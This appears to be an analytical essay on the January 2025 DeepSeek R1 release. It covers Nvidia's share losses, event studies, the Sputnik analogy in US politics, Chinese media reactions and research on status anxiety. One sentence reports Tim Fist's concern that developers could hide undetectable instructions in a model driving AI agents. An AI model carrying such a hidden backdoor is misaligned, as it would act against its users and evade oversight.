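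Use grew even faster on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The closed models of the four leading American developers processed nearly 40 times as many tokens as before, even though their share of the traffic fell from 64% to 23%.

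Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice", which may be too strong, because spending on chips was rising before R1 and nobody can observe what it would have been without cheaper models. AI also became able to do more kinds of work, often using far more tokens per task, and either change would have raised demand even if prices had stayed the same. But investors were wrong to fear that Monday that cheap models would soon leave Nvidia with too few customers.

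Nvidia's share price is a poorer guide to how many chips AI needs, because it fell for largely unrelated reasons while the company's revenue doubled in a year. On 12 November 2026, when chief executive Jensen Huang resigned amid a personal scandal, the shares were down over 14% for the year and back at their July 2025 level, according to *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026). *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) put that week's loss at about $800 billion. *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (AiSeek, 2026) reported another fall of about 13% after the results came out, while the US securities regulator was investigating the company's accounting.

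### What event studies found

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so a fall after an announcement is weak evidence that the announcement caused it. Economists try to separate the two with an event study. They first use earlier data to estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, and then calculate the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return).

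Here *α* is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and *β* is its sensitivity to the market. If Nvidia had an *α* of zero and a *β* of 2, a market fall of 1.5% would predict a fall of 3%. Its actual fall of 17% would then give an abnormal return of −14%. Adding the abnormal returns of several days gives a cumulative abnormal return. The method cannot remove the effect of other news about the same companies on the same days, which is a problem here because R1 came out on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration and in the middle of an earnings season.

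The most careful of the DeepSeek studies, Zhao's *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025), looks at companies that use AI. It covers 3,474 US-listed firms, excluding AI developers and hardware makers. Zhao classed 733 of them as highly exposed to generative AI because the transcripts of their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls contained terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". From 21 to 28 January, these firms earned abnormal returns about 1.2% higher than the rest, after Zhao controlled for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level.

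Zhao attributes the gap to an open model being cheap and to firms being able to run it on their own computers without sending confidential data to OpenAI. Consistent with this, the gap was wider among firms short of money and among those with more secrets to protect. Firms that had mentioned only older kinds of AI gained nothing. The gap did not reverse over the following month, and Zhao found no gap when repeating the test with words about tariffs or with the days before the release.

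Zhao found the opposite for AI providers and hardware suppliers, whose abnormal return averaged −4.6%. That average combines gains and losses, because the group includes Apple and Meta, whose shares rose on 27 January.

The paper is a preliminary draft from a doctoral dissertation and studies a single week that affected every firm at once. Share prices of similar companies tend to move together in such a week, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the test implies. Zhao also multiplies the 1.2% by the exposed firms' combined value of $16.7 trillion to get a gain of $200 billion, which is probably too high. The 1.2% estimate counts every firm equally, but the effect was stronger among small firms, and large firms make up most of the $16.7 trillion. The 1.2% is also a difference between two groups, so part of it could reflect losses among the less exposed firms.

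The studies of American technology shares are much weaker. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), a conference paper, found a significant negative reaction among US semiconductor companies, which was already clear from the index. It also lists "Hudy" among the AI models that R1 challenged, a name that matches no well-known model, which raises doubts about the paper's reliability. Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026), in *Deepseek’s Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers*, followed 11 very large companies for ten trading days on either side of the release. They found negative abnormal returns before, during and after it, and concluded that DeepSeek had disrupted the market. But the losses before the release cannot be a reaction to it, which suggests that something else was depressing these shares throughout.

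The pattern looks different in China. Li, in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, found an average cumulative abnormal return of 5.9% across 152 Chinese-listed AI companies over the release day and the ten trading days after it. The 38 companies that supplied computing power gained 15.1%, and the 99 that built applications gained 4.9%. If investors had thought only that AI now needed fewer chips, the suppliers should have done worse than the application builders.

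The study is weak evidence. Li counted each company once for every day in the period, which turns 152 companies into 1,672 observations and makes the results look over three times as certain as they should. The results also depend on which index represents the market. When Li replaced an index of 300 large companies with a broader one of 1,000, the average gain over ten days shrank to 1.1%, and the gain of 3.6% over twenty days became a loss of 4.2%. Zhao, using a different sample, also found that Chinese firms exposed to generative AI gained, and by more than American ones, so that result is better supported than Li's comparison of suppliers with application companies.

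### A loss for chip sellers, reported as a national defeat

The prices and Zhao's results suggest that investors moved some wealth from the companies that sell the means of making AI to the companies that use it. Many of the expected winners were American, but their $200 billion gain was only about a fifth of the trillion dollars that the sellers lost, and American shareholders as a whole were poorer that Monday. Share prices leave out much of the benefit of cheap AI, though, because it goes to households, universities and businesses with no listed shares.

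Some press coverage treated DeepSeek as a threat to American leadership in AI. Fortune ran an AFP report under the headline *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), and Hansen and Alpert's account opened with worries about "Western AI dominance". MoneyWeek said DeepSeek had upended illusions of American technological leadership, and cited the trillion-dollar loss in share value as evidence.

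Most of the financial reasoning did not depend on DeepSeek being Chinese. If a company in California had released the same model at the same price, investors would have had the same reason to doubt that the world needed so many chips. Price also mattered more than origin in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 arrived at close to American prices and rival Chinese developers suffered the worst losses. Origin still mattered because a Chinese competitor also raised doubts about export controls and about the lead of companies such as OpenAI. Some analysts saw the alarm as a reason to buy. Mills expected it to push Washington to spend more on AI research and infrastructure.

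Nvidia's loss got the attention because it was enormous and happened in a single day. The gains were around 1% each, spread over hundreds of companies, and Zhao's draft measuring them did not appear until July.

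## Who called it a Sputnik moment, and whether the comparison holds

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic minority leader, repeated Marc Andreessen's comparison in the US Senate within a day, on Monday 27 January 2025, while Nvidia's shares were falling. His remarks, titled *Artificial Intelligence* in the official record (Schumer, 2025), described "today's announcement from China" as a warning that Congress had to lead or the country would fall behind, although R1 had come out a week earlier.

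### What people asked for under the name

Schumer made the parallel explicit in a longer speech, apparently the next day, which his office published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He recalled that Sputnik had started a space race "and America won", and asked Republicans to help him pass legislation and invest in AI. He had already made AI a priority in the previous Congress, and DeepSeek gave him a new argument for it.

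Andreessen's own firm wanted nearly the opposite. Its partner Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, called for open models and "low regulatory burdens". He wrote that "many" were talking of a new Sputnik moment, but didn't mention that the best known of them was Andreessen, a founder of his firm. He also blamed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which developers had certain duties to the government. The order only commissioned a study of open-source models, though Rampell thought it was meant to bar them as well.

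Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, many of which build products on other companies' models, so free models and light regulation would be good for its business. Andreessen had also held this position since at least 2023, when he argued in an essay that the greatest risk from AI was that China would come to dominate it.

President Trump called DeepSeek a "wakeup call" for American industry, but also a good sign because it showed that AI could cost less. His AI adviser, David Sacks, took it as support for Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Trump had revoked the order on 20 January, the day R1 came out, so Sacks was defending a decision that had already been made.

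Some companies with military customers talked of war. The day after Trump's inauguration, before the alarm over DeepSeek began, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that Wang and other technology executives had been making this case for years. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, reported that in February the technology chief of Palantir, which sells software to the US armed forces, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China".

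Even people who rejected the comparison could use DeepSeek's success to argue for new state programmes. At a House subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek in April, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a non-profit that campaigns for faster scientific progress, called the analogy "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he still asked for federal prizes for American open models, a government team to assess foreign models before they made headlines, and a research effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project into how AI models work internally. He also wanted to keep the chip controls. Many of these ideas came from a plan his institute had published in March.

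People cited R1 in support of more public money, fewer rules, open models and continued chip controls. The Sputnik story suited all of these proposals because, as Schumer and Rampell both told it, a shock led to a national effort and Americans won the race. Anyone with a policy to propose could present it as the effort needed this time. Most of these people had wanted their policies before R1, which probably did more to help them argue for those policies than to change what they believed. They could still be sincere, since someone who had warned about China for years would naturally see R1 as confirmation.

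### Sputnik and R1 compared

| | Sputnik 1 (1957) | DeepSeek R1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | the Soviet state | a private company funded by a hedge fund |
| Openness | secret technology | published weights and training method |
| Rank | first satellite ever | close match for a model previewed four months earlier |
| Origin of the technology | Soviet | American chips and a model design from Google |
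| Military meaning | its rocket was built as a missile | no direct military use |

The columnist Fareed Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought the first of these differences made DeepSeek "a much bigger deal" in some ways. Sputnik showed Americans that one Soviet programme was ahead, but few concluded that the whole Soviet economy was more advanced than theirs. DeepSeek was a private company doing excellent work cheaply, despite years of American effort to hold China back, in what Zakaria considered the most important technology of the future. He granted that outsiders did not know the true cost, how far DeepSeek had relied on American models, or whether the Chinese government had quietly helped.

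Some Americans suspected the Chinese government. Two days before Andreessen's post, the entrepreneur Neal Khosla called DeepSeek a Chinese state "psyop" meant to make American AI unprofitable, in a post that Hetzner reproduced. Rampell found such charges unconvincing, because China has so many able mathematicians that a conspiracy wasn't needed to explain a breakthrough there.

Zakaria makes a good argument about what R1 revealed of China's abilities, but it relies on the idea that the chip controls had been tried and had failed. Huw Roberts of RUSI, a British defence think tank, replied in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* that DeepSeek had obtained its H800s before they were banned, so the stricter rules had not had time to work. DeepSeek's founder named access to chips as the company's biggest problem.

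Roberts defined a Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses American capabilities. R1 clearly fails that test, since Fist put DeepSeek's best work about eight months behind the leading American models. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, went further, judging that R1 was no technical advance on existing language models and that its real effect was on the economics of AI. This undersells R1 a little, because it leaves out DeepSeek's published training method.

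The sceptics may undersell the efficiency too. Fist thought V3 was not far off the usual fourfold yearly fall in cost. Over eight months that trend predicts a fall by a factor of

4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5.

Yet Fist also estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much as the equivalent American models of eight months before. That would put V3 about fourfold ahead of the trend if it was as good as those models, or about twofold ahead if it was worse by a factor of two, as Dario Amodei judged. The calculation is rough because the American costs are outside estimates, but on these figures DeepSeek deserves more credit than "on trend" suggests.

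The comparison is weakest on openness, because DeepSeek published R1. American engineers in 2025 could read how it worked and build a better model, which they could not do with the Soviet rocket in 1957. Roberts expected Western companies to combine DeepSeek's methods with their larger supply of chips. But publishing a model gives its maker another kind of influence, because organisations that settle on one supplier's models may be slow to change. Fist told the subcommittee that people had downloaded DeepSeek's models over 12 million times by April, compared with 24 million for Meta's.

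Sputnik went up on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States, so the launch itself was evidence of a military threat. Fist did not think Chinese chatbots were an acute danger to national security. He worried more about AI agents, because a developer could hide instructions in the underlying model that nobody knows how to detect. Rampell argued that AI would become a "brain layer for everything", including weapons, which would make a rival's lead in AI more serious than a lead in space. He may be right about AI in general, but R1 was not evidence of such a lead.

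R1 did surprise people as Sputnik had, although the information was public. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that keen analysts had followed the company, while people in the wider American debate "did not see the lab's success coming". Fist compared this with 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a better Chinese chip than Washington had thought possible. He blamed a shortage of officials with the technical knowledge to interpret what Chinese companies publish.

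Malik suspected that the panic had more to do with where R1 came from than with what it could do. If Americans at a university had built it, he argued, people would have admired it without the global alarm. He is probably right about the politicians, but less so about the investors.

Roberts described two ways a real Sputnik moment in AI could happen. Chinese companies might put cheap models to better use across the economy, and Americans would slowly discover a gap in productivity. Or Chinese researchers might succeed with a different approach, such as AI modelled more closely on the brain, while American companies put all their money into ever larger language models. Only the second would come as a sudden shock. He thought China was unlikely to overtake the United States in the medium term if larger models and more computing power kept improving performance. In 2026, US government testers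 measured a lag of about eight months in DeepSeek's V4, which fits that forecast.

A year after the release, the technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *DeepSought*, called it a Sputnik moment that "sputtered", because the AI boom had continued. He still thought it had been a useful lesson. At the time of the release, the economist Daron Acemoglu had written for Project Syndicate that America's AI industry arguably needed shaking up, and that everyone might be better off if its leaders and policymakers learned the right lessons.

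The legal scholar Angela Zhang, also in Project Syndicate, argued that export controls had spurred the innovations they were meant to prevent. This is partly right, since the H800's limits shaped some of DeepSeek's engineering but did not produce its largest saving.

### Liu and Widder on how race talk feeds itself

People acted on the analogy whether or not it was accurate. A study called "AI is Discursive, AI is Material", which its researchers summarised for a general audience in November 2026, examines how this works. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared four sets of writing about DeepSeek from the months after the release: US government texts, articles from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and discussions on the American forum Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site popular with engineers. They organised the material around three themes,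 each linking a physical thing to a political story: sovereignty (the chip), scale (the data centre) and openness (the file of model weights).

The chip gives their clearest result. All four groups discussed the Nvidia chips behind R1, and Liu and Widder summarise the dominant view in each as follows:

| | Official texts | Online discussion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | a chokepoint that leaks | Nvidia's share price |
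| China | a blockade that failed | continued dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software |

The House Select Committee on China, for example, accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. In a March 2025 article, Xinhua called the controls an attempt to strangle Chinese industry and said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that they could work. The committee and Xinhua agreed that the controls had failed to stop DeepSeek, but disagreed over whether to tighten them or give them up.

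Liu and Widder's main claim is that governments and companies use the idea of a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions. People then point to these as proof that a race is under way, and the cycle starts again. The researchers call this "discursive-material articulation". With chips, export controls lead Nvidia to make a weaker chip, a Chinese company does well with it, and American officials cite that success as a reason for more controls. With data centres, the belief that better AI needs more computing justifies spending on the buildings, which then look like evidence for the belief. R1 might have broken this second cycle by getting good results with less computing, but American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made building data centres even more urgent.

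The chip example is convincing because each step is documented. The claim about spending is harder to establish from texts, because the reasons people gave for a decision don't show what they would have done without them. OpenAI had announced Stargate before the alarm began, and large American technology companies had commercial reasons to keep building as demand for AI grew. Talk of a race probably explains more about government restrictions than about company budgets. The comparison between countries is also somewhat uneven, since a news agency stands in for the Chinese government, and people who discuss AI on Reddit and Zhihu are a small, enthusiastic part of each country's public.

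Liu and Widder also write that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". This goes too far, because companies in both countries were competing to build better models, and testers could measure the gap between them. But the commentary did not simply follow the size of that gap. Ducci and Lee make a related argument about the wider US–China "tech war". They think American policy has responded to the stories Americans tell about China's rise as well as to the rise itself. Realists, who explain foreign policy by the balance of power, instead see American hostility as the inevitable result of that rise. The events of winter 2024–25 give Ducci and Lee's view some support, since V3 had narrowed the American lead a month before the alarm began.

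### Pride in China, and a different name

Chinese state media were delighted with R1 but uneasy about the Sputnik label. *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor* (Zhou, 2025), a column in the state-run China Daily on 11 February, conceded that the label "may not inherently carry malice" and attributed it to Western journalists' taste for drama. Zhou called DeepSeek a "morale booster" for a public weary of American restrictions, and quoted an economist who saw its success as a victory for open models over closed ones rather than for China over the United States. Zhou also asked DeepSeek's own model about the label and treated its calm answer as a synthesis of online opinion. The answer is poor evidence of that opinion, because the company trains its model to avoid answers that Beijing would dislike.

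Three days later Xinhua was less restrained, celebrating R1 as an arrival out of nowhere that had put China in the lead, with the United States following. On 17 February Xi Jinping met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Liang Wenfeng and much older figures such as Jack Ma of Alibaba and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei. The invitation mattered because the government had spent several years disciplining technology companies. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the country's leaders believe its technology and economy are. On this account, R1 could affect policy in Beijing as well as in Washington, by changing the leaders' view of China's strength.

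The firmest rejection of the label came much later, in July 2026, on the website of the Communist Party's newspaper. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) attributes the phrase to a "Cold War mentality" that treats every Chinese advance as a threat. It prefers "DeepSeek Moment" and presents the company's cheap, open models as an expression of an ancient Chinese ideal of shared benefit. Neither this article nor Zhou's column is a government statement, but party and state outlets rarely depart far from the official position. The article is also inconsistent, because it contrasts China's civilian research with the military rivalry of the Cold War, yet its opening list of Chinese breakthroughs includes hypersonic systems, a technology best known for missiles.

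Scholars and magazines in China drew similar contrasts. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, an essay on AI's advances and risks, the Fudan University philosopher Wang Xingfu (2025) described DeepSeek's spread through hospitals, schools and government offices as an "AI enlightenment" of the whole people, and its effect on American markets as a fright. A commentary in the journal Beijing Cultural Review contrasted DeepSeek's "human-centered" path with America's runaway technology capital (ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*). Readers of ChinAI, a translation newsletter, chose the commentary by a record margin.

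Ordinary users' posts were more varied in tone. Bei Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 posts about AI ethics on the social network Weibo from August 2023 to January 2025, the month of R1's launch. Official and company accounts stressed compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed eight emotions and made particular use of satire. Because the posts were about ethics, they can't be used to measure patriotic pride, but they give reason to doubt that Xinhua's tone reflected the public's.

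Many of the people building these models did not see themselves as competing with America. One Chinese source told a reporter, later interviewed by the American journalism review CJR, that young engineers had been inspired by OpenAI and were not trying to unseat the United States. By September 2026, at least one DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, was writing about a race, in a blog post translated in Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). He expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year. He reasoned that slowing down would not help, because other companies would carry on and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He was thinking of Anthropic and OpenAI, which he did not trust to share the best AI with everyone, but his reason for carrying on would have been just as strong if those companies had been Chinese.

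## Why a rival's achievement threatens status: theories and experiments

Even if Malik was right that R1's Chinese origin caused much of the alarm, it isn't obvious why a Chinese success should upset Americans who could download the model for free. Political scientists have three main explanations: a rival's success may make a country less safe, take its markets, or lower its status, its rank in the eyes of other states and publics. Status differs from safety and wealth because one state can rise only if another falls. The United States and China can both get richer from AI, but only one can rank first. Status anxiety is the fear that one's country has lost rank or soon will.

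### What each motive predicts

People who warn about a rival tend to mention all these dangers at once, so their speeches are a poor guide to their motives. A better guide is to ask what would alarm or reassure someone who had only one of the three worries.

| | Security | Commerce | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worry | the rival could do harm | the rival takes customers | the country ranks lower |
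| Who should react most | armed forces, intelligence agencies, countries within reach | competing companies and their investors | leaders and citizens who take pride in the country's rank |
| What should alarm them | new means of harm, public or secret | lower prices and lost sales | visible firsts and surprises |
| What should calm them | defences, inspections, proof of harmlessness | recovering sales, protection from imports | a visible success of their own |

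Status theory predicts that a visible first will provoke a much stronger reaction than an equally important gain that nobody sees. President Kennedy reasoned this way in November 1962, in a taped meeting with the head of NASA. He brought up a costly American particle accelerator that experts called the best in the world. "I'm sorry, that's wonderful, but nobody knows anything about it," he said, and he insisted on beating the Soviet Union to the Moon. Someone worried only about security would reason differently, because a secret weapon can be more dangerous than one displayed in public.

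The market fall of January 2025 fits a commercial explanation well, since the sellers of chips and electricity lost money and many users of AI gained. The politicians' reaction is harder to classify. As status theory would predict, they became alarmed when R1 and a famous app appeared, rather than when V3 came out in December. But most investors had overlooked V3 too, despite having money at stake, and people can't react to something they haven't noticed, whatever their motive. A better test would be an advance that officials knew about but the public did not.

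Reactions to an ally's success can also help separate concern about status from concern about sales or security. Companies that lose sales should mind an allied competitor as much as a hostile one, while security officials should mind it much less. People who care about rank should still be upset if the ally overtakes them.

### Relative gains

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists argued over a closely related puzzle: why a state would refuse a deal that left it better off. Joseph Grieco's answer in 1988 was that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival, as well as about what they gain in themselves. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a study guide to Grieco's article, gives his formula:

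*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *U* is the state's satisfaction with the outcome, *V* is its own gain, *W* is the rival's gain, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Suppose a new technology is worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China. American satisfaction is then 2 − 3*k*:

| Sensitivity *k* | Satisfaction *U* | American view of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | pleased |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | barely pleased |
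| 2/3 | 0 | indifferent |
| 1 | −1 | aggrieved |

The gains are the same in every row, with Americans 2 better off, but when *k* is above the turning point of 2/3 they would still rather the technology had never appeared. In general the turning point is *V*/(*W* − *V*), so a state that gains a lot will put up with a wider gap.

Grieco attributed *k* mainly to fear that a partner who gains more today may turn the difference into military or bargaining power tomorrow. But the same formula would describe a state whose leaders simply hate being behind. Someone who knows only that Americans resented R1 can't use the formula to tell whether they felt that fear or just hated being behind.

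Robert Powell replied that states need not care about gaps in themselves. In his model, each state wants only as much as possible for itself in the long run, and a gap matters when the rival could use it to win a war worth fighting. If war would do too much damage to be worthwhile, the gap stops mattering and the two can cooperate. In principle, this helps tell the motives apart, because a lead that nobody can turn into force should still bother a state that cares about status but not one that cares about security.

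Duncan Snidal objected that Grieco's problem is at its worst when there are only two states. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, summarises his point: two states find it easier to cooperate when they also face others outside the deal. A simplified version of Grieco's formula shows why. Let *W* stand for the average gain of all the state's rivals, and suppose it has five, of which one gains 5 and the rest nothing. The average is 1, so

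*U* = 2 − *k*(1 − 2) = 2 + *k*.

The state is now pleased at every value of *k*. It has lost ground to one rival but gained on four.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), a debate among the three men, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. He thought Powell's model constructive but said it left out other reasons for caring about gaps. The project description on CORDIS gives a different objection, that Snidal's conclusion fails for public goods, which everyone can use whether or not they helped to pay. This claim comes from a researcher's master's dissertation, so it shouldn't carry much weight, but it is relevant because a model with open weights is close to a public good. Snidal's argument gives little reassurance about frontier AI, because Americans and Chinese mostly compare themselves with each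 other, which is nearly the two-state case in which he agreed that gaps matter most.

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) comes closest in this debate to the test with an ally. He studied how American officials responded as Japanese industry caught up in fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Some officials worried about relative gains in all three industries, but the worry shaped policy more for aircraft and satellites than for television. Hardly anyone expected Japan to attack the United States, so Powell's condition can't explain much of this. Concern about status might explain it, but so might commercial interests. Aircraft and satellites also have more military uses than televisions, and officials may have feared depending on a foreign supplier for them.

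### Theories of how states lose and seek status

Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) is one of the most systematic attempts to test whether status matters. He defines a status concern as the gap between the rank a country thinks it deserves and the rank other states give it. According to a discussion of the book by Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*), Renshon found that states with a larger status deficit are more likely to start military disputes and wars. He also found that states usually compare themselves with a local group of peers rather than the whole world, and that starting a conflict raises a state's status on average, almost as much as starting one and winning it.

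Renshon thinks leaders do this by calculation more than in anger. Other states have a settled idea of what a country can do, and they think more highly of it when it publicly exceeds their expectations. This part of the theory fits DeepSeek well, even though no fighting was involved. The company was little known, so R1 did far more for China's reputation in AI than the same model from Google would have done for America's. The finding about deficits is less useful for explaining the alarm in Washington, because Americans were already recognised as leaders in AI and feared losing that position. China, a rising state with a claim to more respect, looks more like the countries in Renshon's data.

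Two of the reviewers raise problems that bear on technology races. Robert Trager points out that a state with a status deficit is almost by definition strong for its rank, so some of what Renshon attributes to frustrated status could be due to power. Barry O'Neill disputes the idea that status is only a matter of rank. He argues that people can defer to others by different amounts, so there is no reason to assume in advance that the distance between first and second doesn't count. R1 narrowed the gap with the best American models without overtaking them, so it lowered Americans' status if distance counts, but not if only rank does.

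Joslyn Barnhart puts more weight on emotion. In her own research, as Levy's introduction to the roundtable describes it, she argues that states are especially likely to compete for status after a public humiliation or an act of disrespect, because these provoke anger. Her evidence includes the European scramble for African colonies. R1's release was public, but DeepSeek did nothing to insult Americans. The theory fits the Chinese side better, since Xinhua treated the American chip controls as an attack and R1 as the answer to them.

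Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* (2018) explains why governments buy things that seem poor value. She borrows the idea of conspicuous consumption, in which people buy expensive goods partly because they are expensive. An aircraft carrier or a giant scientific instrument shows that a country can afford one, which poorer countries can't easily fake. R1 doesn't fit this account well, because it was famous for being cheap. But a cheap success may threaten the leader's status in a way an expensive one would not, because if $6 million seemed to buy what Americans were spending billions on, spending billions no longer proved that Americans were ahead.

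Dominant states compete for status too, according to Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon. They compared the American Moon programme with seven huge naval expeditions that Chinese emperors sent to the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433. The Yongle emperor, who began the voyages, had seized the throne from his nephew and needed to prove his right to it. His fleets persuaded foreign rulers to acknowledge him as their superior. They sailed only known seas and cost far more than any trade or military advantage could justify. Musgrave and Nexon argue that both efforts were a response to doubts about leadership and ended once those doubts had passed.

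What counts as proof of leadership also changes. Foreign tribute mattered at the Ming court, colonies mattered in nineteenth-century Europe, and a lead in AI seems to matter now. But unlike the Moon landings, AI has obvious military and commercial uses, so spending on it could easily outlast any anxiety about status.

### What the experiments found

All these theories depend on people caring about their country's rank. Many Americans evidently do, and they were used to worrying about decline well before DeepSeek. Schulman (2025), in *Status Threat, Campaign Rhetoric, and US Foreign Policy*, cites a 2019 survey in which 53% expected China to overtake the United States as the main superpower within 30 years. In every American National Election Studies survey since 2002, more people have said that the country's position had weakened over the past year than said it had strengthened.

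According to Schulman's summary, Ryan Powers and Renshon concluded in *International Status Concerns and Domestic Support for Political Leaders* (2023) that the public punishes presidents for events that lower the country's status. This gives a president a reason to respond to a rival's success even if he thinks it harmless.

Schulman's own experiments look at what happens when politicians stir up the anxiety themselves. In the summer of 2023 he asked 2,283 American adults to read about an imaginary presidential candidate who supported either better technology or a stronger military. For some of them, chosen at random, the candidate also warned that America was falling behind. The candidate never promised to do anything. Schulman then asked how likely the candidate was to push for more spending and to get it, and whether the words amounted to a promise. He reports these differences (all figures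 are percentages):

| Issue | What respondents judged | No warning | Warning of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | would get more spending | 53.5 | 56.1 |
| Technology | had made a promise | 42.5 | 48.6 |
| Military | would push for more spending | 66.1 | 69.3 |
| Military | would get more spending | 57.3 | 59.6 |
| Military | had made a promise | 49.2 | 57.3 |

The effects on perceived promises are moderate, at 6 and 8 points. The effects on whether the candidate would get more spending are small and significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. But all the effects are in the same direction, and Schulman registered his prediction in advance. A politician who talks about decline seems to commit himself to action without meaning to.

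His second experiment, with 933 people, tested whether a leader can get out of that commitment. Everyone read the warning about technology. Some then learned that the leader had acted on it once in office, and others that the leader had not. Some of the inactive leaders offered an excuse. Blaming the other party helped a little, and so did saying that the real danger of decline lay in some other field. Leaders who said that technology should be a matter for cooperation after all did no better than those who gave no excuse. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated leaders who followed through 41 points stronger than leaders who turned to cooperation.

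That effect is very large, and it is discouraging for anybody who hopes that politicians will first warn of an AI race and then negotiate a slowdown. But the experiment doesn't show how much of it is due to status. Every respondent read a warning of decline, so there was no comparison with a leader who backed better technology without that warning and then did nothing. Voters might punish that leader nearly as much for failing to act. The cooperative leader also seems to have gained nothing by changing course, whereas a real president might return with a signed treaty.

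Schulman uses these results to argue with Musgrave and Nexon about whom leaders want to impress when they seek status. They think Kennedy wanted to impress foreigners, noting that the Moon programme was not popular at home when it began. Schulman replies with a Gallup poll from June 1961, in which more people opposed than favoured spending $7–9 billion on a landing, yet 72% thought it important to be ahead of Russia in space. Both sides can be right, because a president may want foreign respect and also fear voters who want it. Public opinion on AI may be similar, with people saying they want to win but not wanting to pay for it.

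Fear of losing status can also affect leaders' judgement. In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), Renshon tested political and military leaders and found that this fear made them more inclined to keep funding a failing investment because they had already spent so much on it. Leaders who felt powerful were less affected. If the same is true of AI, an official afraid of falling behind China may be slow to cancel a programme that isn't working.

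It is much less clear that a single achievement changes a country's rank. *The possibilities and limits of international status* (2024) combines a new survey with data from several older ones to see how foreign aid affects what people think of the countries that give it. It concludes that such acts may raise a state's standing among its peers but probably won't alter the global hierarchy. Aid is routine and R1 was a surprise, so the result may not apply to R1. If it does, Americans in January 2025 feared a larger loss of rank than they had suffered.

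None of these experiments measured how people felt after seeing a rival's new technology. The claim that DeepSeek's release provoked status anxiety therefore rests on analogy and on what people wrote and said at the time.

### Why status is hard to separate from security

In *The Status of Status in World Politics*, MacDonald and Parent question whether the research on status is as settled as it looks. They find that the usual definition does not separate standing, which is a place in a ranking, from membership of a group. Only one country can have the best AI model, but several can belong to the group that builds frontier models, and admitting another takes little away from the existing members. A government that wants membership is therefore much easier to satisfy than one that wants to be first. MacDonald and Parent also think scholars have paid too little attention to the ways status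 can help states avoid conflict. A country might, for instance, want to be admired for its restraint.

Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, objects that theorists apply psychological findings to whole states when most of those findings are about individuals. A country contains many people who disagree about whether a rival has outdone them, and some of them stand to benefit from saying it has. The American response to DeepSeek supports Ward's objection, since Schumer, Rampell and Trump drew quite different lessons from the company's success.

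If Ward is right, researchers should study how particular groups persuade others that the country has lost rank. *Rational Illusions* (2025), which examines the Boer War of 1899–1902, argues that domestic groups build "hierarchies of their own making", which can justify a policy even if no other country recognises them. R1 could also be ranked in several ways. Its results in competition mathematics or its App Store ranking could be used to argue that China had caught up, and its poor recall of facts to argue that it had not. Talk of decline also does not simply increase as a country declines. Schulman cites research on the British parliament, where such talk was most common when the country's relative wealth was stagnant rather than when it was falling fast.

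The main difficulty is that concerns about security and status usually lead to the same behaviour. Jack Levy gives an example from July 1914, when Sergey Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, told his colleagues that if Russia failed to protect Serbia it would "have to take second place among the Powers". Renshon reads this as a statement about status. Levy and a co-author read the crisis as a matter of power, in which Russia stood to lose influence in the Balkans and its reputation for standing firm. In a report to the tsar the next day, Sazonov wrote about the balance of power and hardly mentioned honour. He may have meant both, and may not have distinguished between them.

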